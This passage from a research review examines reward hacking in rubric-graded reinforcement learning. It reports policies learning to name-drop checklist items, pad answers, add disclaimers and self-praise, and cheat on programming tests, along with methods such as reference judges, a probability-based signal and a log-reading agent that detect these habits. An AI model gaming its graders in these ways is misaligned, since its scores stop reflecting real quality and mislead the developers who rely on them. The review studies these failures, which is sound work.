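| The reason or qualification is missing | 16.6% | Explains why paracetamol is safer | Paracetamol is safer |
| A related idea replaces the required one | 8.3% | Warns of bacterial infection | Warns of skin irritation |
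| Too few items | 3.1% | Lists three warning signs | Lists one |

Giving credit for a topic match rewards name-dropping most directly, because an answer can earn the point by mentioning the right subject without making the required claim. The judge also tends to infer unstated claims, which helps vague answers in a similar way. For example, "Be careful with other painkillers" is hard to fault, and a generous judge will credit it as the required warning about aspirin.

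The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but each category's share of the mistakes was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A better judge therefore seems to reduce the reward for name-dropping without changing which shortcuts are rewarded. Both stages of the classification depend on language models, so the ranking of the larger categories is more reliable than the exact shares.

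### Two scores that move apart

Yang and colleagues used a simpler comparison in their work on rubric dropout, which removes random criteria from the reward at each training step. GPT-4o mini (the training judge) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the reference judge) graded the same answers to prompts from outside the training set. The researchers ran this comparison only every 20 steps because the reference judge cost about 20 times as much as the training judge. The score gap is the difference between the two judges' scores. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training judge marks as met but the reference judge rejects. Unlike the exploitation rate, the overclaim fraction includes mistakes that were there from the start of training, but it needs only one reference judge.

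When an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained on medical prompts without dropout, its scores from the training judge and the reference judge both rose until about step 240. The reference judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the training judge's kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. Late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every late science answer hit the length limit.

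Yang and colleagues base their conclusion on the direction of the two curves and disregard the size of the gap. If the reference judge were stricter by a constant amount, its curve would be lower but have the same shape, so constant strictness can't explain why one score falls while the other rises. A bias against long, formulaic answers could explain it, because the reference judge's score would fall as the policy wrote more of them. They acknowledge that their test might not rule out such a bias.

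Rubric dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. The table gives averages over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and subject | Reference score, no dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout | Overclaim, no dropout | Overclaim, 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 40.4 | 37.2 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 47.1 | 41.2 |
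| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 46.7 | 43.4 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 57.6 | 55.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 48.3 | 44.1 |

Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout helped by reducing the later decline. With 50% dropout, the reference score in the 8B science runs fell 16.4 points from its peak. Stopping training at the peak would have helped more than dropout, but a developer needs a reference judge to identify the peak.

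The gains in medicine may be partly chance. Yang and colleagues repeated a run in only one setting, the 4B medical policy with 50% dropout. One run scored 26.2, which gives the 3.0-point gain in the table, and the other scored 23.1, slightly below the score without dropout. The 8B science policy gained 6 to 7 points, about twice the difference between those two runs.

Dropout can also remove a criterion but leave a near-copy in place. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or removed each group as a unit, which raised the reference score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain, again for the 4B medical policy, is measured against the weaker of the two ordinary dropout runs. The first grouped run scored 1.1 points lower than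 the stronger one.

A developer can also use the training judge as the second judge by having it regrade the answers under stricter instructions. But this requires someone to know which trick to forbid, whereas a stronger judge may reject a trick that nobody has noticed.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a sign of trouble that needs no judge at all. Their signal, the self-internalization gap, measures how closely the policy's ordinary answers resemble those it writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, the calculation has four steps:

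1. Show the policy a test prompt together with its rubric, and tell it to follow the criteria without mentioning them. Sample ten answers.
2. For each answer, record the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and record the average log-probability that the same policy assigns to the same answer.
4. Subtract the value from step 2 from the value from step 3, and average over all answers to the 300 test prompts.

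In symbols,

$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big]$$

If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the log-probability gap is $\ln(0.40/0.50)$, or about −0.22. This gap should shrink towards zero as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it. If the policy instead learns tricks that raise only the training judge's scores, the gap should stop shrinking and may widen.

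Within each of the four main runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the reference panel's score. Any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will be closely correlated, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked (came closest to zero) within 100 steps of the panel's highest score, whereas the training judge's score was highest at or near the end. In the tests with larger policies, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for following the training judge. The gap's peak was the better place to stop, but stopping late would have lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs.

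The comparison makes sense only if the answers written with the rubric stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two runs with the weak judge. In medicine, the panel scored those answers between 75% and 83% throughout training, about twice what it gave the policy's ordinary answers, or more. They also ruled out length as the explanation, since answers grew most in the runs with the weak judge, where the gap stopped closing.

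Computing the signal requires access to the policy's probabilities, so outsiders can't do it for most commercial models. The signal also doesn't show which habit has developed. Its most serious limitation is that it treats the rubric as the standard, so it won't flag a policy that pads its answers because the rubric rewards coverage. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training and gave no warning, yet judges who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model's shorter answers to the final policy's.

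### Planting a known preference

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which features the judge favours or when the policy began to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL in which both are known. One judge grades each answer against the rubric, and a second judge looks only for a feature that the researchers have chosen to reward. The policy trains on the combined score:

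$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

The first judge gives a score $r_{\text{clean}}$ between 0 and 1, and $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The researchers can track the two parts separately, but the policy trains only on the total.

They planted four preferences, one per run:

- specific words, such as "empower" in instruction-following answers and closing phrases with "feel free" in health answers
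- a warm tone, with blessings or reassuring closing remarks
- self-praise, such as a final sentence stating that the answer meets the user's needs
- a fixed format with three parts

Qwen3-4B trained with each preference on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one from HealthBench.

The onset of hacking is the first step at which the average bonus reaches a threshold and the feature appears in a large enough share of the highest-scoring answers. Since each bonus is worth 0.5, an average of 0.10 means 20% of answers earned it. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, with average bonuses of 0.08 to 0.12 and shares of 15% to 30%, and took the step they produced most often as the onset.

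| Prompts | Planted preference | Onset (range) | Odds ratio | Benchmark score after training | Log-reading agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 | 482 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 | 383 |
| Instructions | Specific words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 | 132 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 | 454 |
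| Health | Specific words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 | 86 |
| Health | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 | 75 |

Hacking did not appear in the other two runs, which rewarded a warm tone in instruction-following answers and the three-part format in health answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to find them in the time available.

### Why some preferences are found sooner

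The odds ratio in the table compares good answers (clean score above 0.5) with poor ones from the first 60 steps, before hacking began in any run. It is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor one does, so a ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both groups. The policies tended to find a feature earlier when its ratio was higher. Training already reinforces good answers, so a feature that often accompanies them becomes more common even before the bonus has much effect. Self-praise was more common in poor answers, so the reward for quality initially discouraged it.

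The evidence for this explanation is limited, since it comes from six runs and depends heavily on the two with self-praise. How often the policy produced each feature at the start probably matters too.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested that factor directly. Their judges checked answers to mathematics problems and had real weaknesses, such as accepting a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. The researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 such patterns, then fine-tuned a small policy to produce them at different rates. Before reinforcement learning, they multiplied the two numbers for each pattern:

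$$\text{exposure} = \text{how often the policy produces it} \times \text{how often the judge accepts it}$$

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified that pattern in 6 of these runs, and the policy's starting rate alone in 2. This matters for checking a grader in advance, because the tests of edited answers measure only the second factor.

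Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives an accepted answer an advantage of about 2.5 if it is the only one accepted, but only about 0.5 if the judge accepts six. A trick is therefore reinforced most strongly when the policy can rarely earn the reward without it.

Before the researchers added the patterns in this experiment to the model's answers, the original model produced one in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Disclaimers and extra explanation are already common in most models' answers, so even a small preference for them could give them high exposure. Lyu and colleagues did not test this. Their judges also gave all-or-nothing rewards, whereas a disclaimer usually earns only part of a rubric's points.

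A model that finds a preference may still take time to exploit it fully. In most of the CHERRL runs the feature spread quickly after onset, but the three-part format spread slowly. When Wang, Hao and colleagues asked the untrained model to produce each feature, it succeeded 66% of the time with the format and at least 95% of the time with the other three features. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made hacking start earlier but did not make the format spread faster. The habits in this report are easy to write, so difficulty is unlikely to slow their spread.

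Of the four planted preferences, the one for particular words is closest to name-dropping, and the policies learned it within about 120 steps. It is probably easier to learn than name-dropping, because the same word earns the bonus on every prompt, while useful technical terms change with the question. Self-praise resembles a compliance claim. The researchers did not plant a preference for hedging or length.

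### What the benchmarks showed

Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and 42.8 on HealthBench. Training on the clean reward alone raised these scores to 33.3 and 47.4. All three policies that hacked the instruction-following reward ended below the starting model, as did the health policy that praised itself. The other two health policies improved by less than half as much as the one trained on the clean reward, a shortfall that a developer would miss by comparing them only with the starting model.

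A general benchmark could be even less informative. On Arena-Hard, which relies on an LLM judge, the policy trained to praise itself on instruction-following prompts scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the starting model and 8.5 for the policy trained on the clean reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the judge gave higher scores to answers with some of the learned habits.

### An agent that reads the training logs

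The researchers also built an agent, a language model with tools, to find the onset of a habit from training logs. The logs it reads contain the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, proposes a suspicious feature, measures how common that feature is at different steps, and narrows down when it began to spread.

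With Qwen3.5-plus as the underlying model, the agent's estimates of the onset were off by an average of 20 steps. The largest error, 82 steps, was for the format preference, which emerged so gradually that the estimate still fell within the range of plausible onsets. Simpler monitors read three answers at each of 16 fixed steps and missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. Giving them the score as well did not help. A habit such as ending with "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single answer and stands out only when someone compares how often it appears over time.

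General coding agents found hacking in every run but were less accurate about when it began. In the health run with self-praise, one agent attributed the hacking to growing length and placed its start 302 steps too early. In the instruction-following run with the format preference, another attributed it to formatting and was 180 steps early. These count as errors because only the planted preference counts as correct in the test. The policies may have been padding their answers by then, and an alarm about an unplanted habit would still be useful.

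The agent can also date the onset correctly but misdiagnose the habit. In the health run with a planted preference for warm closings, two versions of the specialised agent estimated the onset to within 15 steps, but one diagnosed padding with remarks about the answer and the other diagnosed wordiness. The accuracy score doesn't cover the diagnosis, which a developer would need to repair the reward. All six test runs contained hacking, so the test also doesn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

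### Reference judges are models too

All these methods except simple counts and the signal from the policy's probabilities depend on a language model to recognise a good answer. The evidence that the probability signal is accurate also comes from a panel of models. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking features that a correction did not target, but this has the same problem wherever a model measures the features or the quality. If the training judge and the reference judge share a weakness, a trick that exploits it will look like real improvement.

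Using several judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth is

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. With the same correlation, a panel of three would be worth about 1.7 votes. Errors in grading rubrics may be more or less correlated than this, but Kohli also found about two effective votes in a test where the judges chose the better of two answers.

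Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and scientific experts on about 6,400 criteria. On a measure that gives equal weight to recognising passes and failures, the three panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. The strong training judge scored about 80 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The panel members therefore agreed with the experts about as well as the strong training judge did, and scored about 3 to 7 points higher than the weak one. Some of the strong judge's 92% agreement with the panel may come from shared mistakes. The answers came from GPT-4 models that had not trained against any of these judges, so the comparison doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a model that has learned to score well with one.

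To check CHERRL's clean judge, two of the researchers graded answers from 24 steps of the training runs. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That average covers all the steps, so it doesn't show whether the judge became less accurate once the shortcuts had spread.

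## Whether the habits carry over to other tasks and model families

Saying that a habit generalises can mean that it arises again whenever someone trains a model on a similar reward, that a model which learned it on one task also shows it on another, or that many graders share the preference behind it. Each claim needs different evidence. Repeating a training run with new prompts or a larger model tests whether the habit arises again, but not whether it spreads between tasks, because each trained model learns from its own rewards.

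### The same habit in new training runs

When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, both exploited the weak judge about as much as the original 7-billion-parameter policy had. Size may have delayed the decline in quality. The panel's score peaked at step 250 for the smallest policy and step 200 for the middle one, but the largest policy's score was still at its highest when its run ended at step 400. The results for the two larger policies cover undeserved credit in general, not disclaimers or length.

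*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that the medical policy's appropriateness score on the physicians' criteria fell at both model sizes it tested. The 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell from 62.5 to 29.5, a somewhat larger drop than the 4-billion-parameter policy's.

The subject of the prompts matters more. In the science runs of Mahmoud and colleagues, answers became 2.4 times as long with the weak judge and 1.6 times as long with the strong one, compared with 4.1 and 2.8 times in medicine. Overall ratings given without the rubric fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.26 and 0.95 in medicine. But the science policy trained with the strong judge still won only 37.6% of comparisons with the untrained model.

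*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate 4-billion-parameter policies for medicine, science, dialogue and writing, with three random seeds each, and measured appropriateness on 200 prompts per subject. The physicians' criteria apply only to medicine, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers on four general criteria: whether an answer deals with the main request first, fits the user's situation, contains only material that helps, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. Two judges also compared whole answers without a rubric. The last two columns of the table include only pairs with a clear verdict.

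| Subject | Appropriateness, untrained model | Change after training on the sum | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | 1% | 90% |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | 0% | 1% |

The same kind of training therefore made medical answers worse and writing better. In science, the two judges disagreed almost completely, apparently because they gave completeness different weight. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs, but at most 1% of the trained model's answers passed its check for needless material, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's. GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answer in 151 pairs and the trained model's in 15, with no clear verdict in the rest.

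Neither judge is clearly wrong. The science prompts came from ResearchQA, a set of questions about the research literature, and someone who asks such a question may want a long survey. Grouped scoring improved medical advice, but on the science prompts the policy trained on it sometimes left out niche methods that a full survey would list.

The prompt set also mattered in experiments by Wang, Hao and colleagues, where the planted preference for a warm tone took hold only on health prompts.

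### Why some subjects suffer more

Rubrics differ in how easily a policy can earn points. To measure this, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* extended its medical edit test to the other subjects. The test records how the summed reward, in points out of 100, changes when the untrained model's answers to 300 training prompts per subject are edited.

| Subject | Name a checklist item without analysing it | Add correct material that no criterion required | Naming edits that left the reward unchanged |
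|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | 37 of 300 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | 66 of 300 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | 71 of 300 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | 195 of 300 |

Name-dropping raised scores substantially only in medicine. A science criterion might require the derivation of a threshold energy, and a name alone would not meet it. Adding relevant but unrequested material raised scores in every subject, so a model trained on science questions could still gain by elaborating. The researchers suggest that medicine suffered most because both habits raised scores there.

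Writing does not fit this account. The reward for unrequested material was almost as large in writing as in medicine, and adding it made the edited answers fail the check for needless material more often than in any other subject. Yet the trained policies' writing became more appropriate. The researchers suggest that these policies may weave new material into the text instead of appending it. When they tested placement, the reward in medicine and science was about the same either way. In writing and dialogue, the rewards for the two placements differed by 4 to 12 points, but the woven-in versions were also longer. A simpler possibility is that extra text can improve a story or essay because the user asked for the text itself, whereas extra advice cannot improve an urgent referral.

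The science rubrics also had fewer criteria, an average of 7.5 per question, some with negative weights. Rubrics for the other subjects averaged 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. With only four subjects, the researchers could not separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of the task.

The remedies also worked better on some tasks than on others. Having the judge read the checklist and give one overall score recovered most of the lost appropriateness in dialogue, but at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost in science. The full method, which also rewrites the criteria in groups, recovered 7.5 points in science.

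These repetitions are less independent than they might seem from the number of runs, because both teams trained Qwen models and took most of their rubrics from RubricHub. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used a different collection for its science rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues used RubricHub for science and also found a smaller decline there than in medicine, so the choice of collection probably does not explain the whole difference between the two subjects.

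### From one task to another

The closest evidence that disclaimers and length carry over comes from within medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues tested their medical policy on HealthBench, which was not used in its training. The table compares the results with those on held-out prompts from the collection used in training. Judges without the rubric gave the ratings on the seven-point scale.

| Change from the untrained model | Prompts like those in training | HealthBench |
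|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 2.8 times as long | 1.7 times as long |
| Disclaimer criteria met | +34.9 points | +10.8 points |
| Criteria for lists of items met | +18.1 points | +10.7 points |
| Rating for completeness | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Rating for factual correctness | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Rating for conciseness | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Overall rating | −1.02 | −0.24 |

On HealthBench, every change is in the same direction but smaller. The untrained model already met 45.4% of HealthBench's disclaimer criteria, compared with 25.6% on the other prompts, so it had less room to gain. Judges without the rubric also objected less. Among prompts where judges reached a majority verdict both with and without the rubric, those without it preferred the untrained model's answer on 57% of HealthBench prompts and 82% of the others. The policy evidently did not learn to add disclaimers only to the kinds of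 prompt it had trained on. However, both sets consist of medical questions, where disclaimers are common, so the result does not show whether the policy would add them to questions on other subjects, such as cooking.

Two recent studies test transfer between less similar tasks, from programming to short texts. Both use School of Reward Hacks, a collection of text tasks published by Taylor and colleagues in 2025. Each prompt describes a crude grading method. One task is to write a thank-you note that will be scored by how many phrases such as "grateful" it contains. Stuffing the note with those phrases resembles name-dropping, except that the prompt states what the grader counts, whereas in ordinary training a model has to learn what the grader rewards from its scores.

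Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, in programming environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. On one set of separate programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%. On text tasks, its rate of exploiting the stated metric was already high and rose only slightly. This is weak evidence that learning a shortcut in code makes a model more likely to stuff keywords into text.

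Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow a written set of rules, including one against gaming evaluations. Before any training on cheating, these versions exploited the text tasks less often than the original model. After training in the programming environments, they exploited the text tasks about half as often as the original model with the same training, even though they had also learned to cheat on the programming tasks. Adding rewards for following the rules in conversation to the programming runs did not reduce cheating on programming tasks. In this model, at least, exploiting a metric in text and cheating on a programming test seem to be partly separate behaviours.

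In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tested whether a correction carries over from programming tasks to text tasks. They studied Qwen3.5-27B as it worked on programming tasks and found directions in its internal representations that distinguish reasoning about cheating from reasoning that rejects it. Shifting the representations away from cheating while the model worked reduced cheating on programming tasks and greatly reduced exploitation of the text tasks.

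The result suggests that the model represents the two kinds of exploitation in partly similar ways, but it doesn't suggest that learning one teaches the model the other. Meek and colleagues also had to adapt the correction. They used 91 of the 400 text tasks to adjust its settings, and for the most effective method they fitted new directions using examples suited to those tasks.

Pushing a model in one of the researchers' directions might add caveats to its answers. They built this direction from reasoning in which the model cited rules against cheating, and the words most closely associated with it include "compliance", "refuse" and "disclaimer". On the text tasks, they had a judge look for exploitation and degenerate answers, which would not reveal added caveats.

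Neither study isolates hedging or padding, and none of the training studies discussed here tests whether either habit, learned on one kind of task, carries over to a very different kind. Lamparth and colleagues came close when they trained policies on general prompts and tested them on trivia, but they were studying the effect of a length penalty. To test this directly, researchers could reward a policy for disclaimers only in health answers, then count the disclaimers in its answers about history or programming. They would also need to train a second policy on the same health prompts without that reward, since any training can change a model's general style.

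### Preferences that graders share

If many graders make the same mistake, policies can learn the same shortcut without any transfer between tasks. Mahmoud and colleagues found some evidence of shared leniency. Before choosing their training judges, they had seven candidates grade an untrained model's answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and compared the verdicts with the majority verdict of their panel. The table shows four of the seven. Undeserved credit is the share of all criteria that the candidate passed and the panel failed, and missed credit is the reverse.

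| Candidate judge | Medicine: undeserved | Medicine: missed | Science: undeserved | Science: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

In both subjects, all seven judges gave undeserved credit more often than they withheld deserved credit. But the sample is narrow, since six of the seven came from OpenAI. The comparison would also look different if the panel itself were too strict.

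All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested gave lower scores to answers that opened with an expression of doubt, but some preferred longer answers and others preferred shorter ones.

A reward model can also acquire a preference from very little data. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen, mainly to test whether a preference for harmful advice spreads from one field to others. As a harmless comparison, they also trained each model on 1,000 pairs of medical answers in which both answers gave sound advice and the label favoured the politer one.

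The politer answers were also longer, averaging 138.5 tokens against 107.2, and contained more hedging words, 6.05 against 4.43. Puri and Prakash then tested the politeness training on 799 new pairs, each with one sound and one harmful answer, covering medicine and seven other fields. They measured the rank correlation between how strongly the reward model preferred one answer and how many more hedging words that answer contained. It rose from 0.07 before the politeness training to 0.26 after. The reward model had evidently become more sensitive to hedging, or to something that accompanies hedging, on pairs unlike those it had trained on.

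In the new pairs, the harmful answers contained an average of 3.40 hedging words, against 2.63 in the sound ones. The original reward models never scored the harmful answer higher. After the politeness training, the Llama-based model did so in 9.5% of pairs, and Puri and Prakash suggest that its new preference for hedging may be part of the reason.

It is hard to tell whether hedging itself caused the change, because the politer answers were also longer and tended to be less specific. They had about 4.4 hedging words per 100 tokens and the others about 4.1, so most of the extra hedges came with the extra length. In the paper's printed example, about afternoon headaches, the politer answer offers thanks and sympathy, while the less polite one names possible causes. Contrary to the average pattern, the less polite answer also contains more doubt words.

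The extra training also shrank the Llama-based model's average reward gap between sound and harmful answers from about 37 points to 3. The correlation with hedging could therefore have risen partly because the model's scores depended less on the content of the advice. No one trained a policy on these scores.

### Differences between model families

Comparing families fairly requires training them in the same way. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, using Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They were studying whether a lie detector can help preference training produce honest models. As a side check, they used GPT-4o to search batches of answers for unnatural text and repeated formulas.

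The Llama models used only mild stock phrases, such as opening with "Certainly" or closing with "Would you like additional information?" The smallest Qwen model opened nearly every answer with "Unfortunately", followed by "I must inform you" or "I must disclose", and later changed direction with "However". Many of these answers were truthful. Hollinsworth and colleagues infer that the model had learned a style that earned a high reward regardless of the answer's content. Scoring the same answers with and without the opening would test this.

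The contrast between the Qwen and Llama models may reflect size more than family. The Qwen model was smaller than any of the Llama models, and its reward model was also the smallest because each reward model started from the same original model as the policy it trained. The "Unfortunately" opening may have come from imitation rather than the reward. Before reinforcement learning, each policy learned to imitate the preferred answers in the dataset. Truthful answers there often had to disclose awkward information, such as a leak of the user's personal data, and "Unfortunately" is a natural way to begin them.

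Most of the evidence about what policies learn comes from Qwen and Llama models. The two rubric studies compared above trained Qwen models, as did Ryu and colleagues, Xia and colleagues, Motwani and colleagues, and Wang, Hao and colleagues. Singhal and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama models. Exceptions include the Pythia model that Park and colleagues taught to write longer answers, and gpt-oss-20b, which Khursheed and colleagues tested for exploiting stated metrics but not for hedging or padding.

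Results could differ in other families because their models start with different habits. Lyu and colleagues found that a policy's starting habits help determine which trick it exploits first. A model that seldom writes disclaimers might therefore take longer to learn that they earn points. Zhang and colleagues found wordiness in released models from six families, so it is not limited to Qwen and Llama, but its cause in the released models is unknown.
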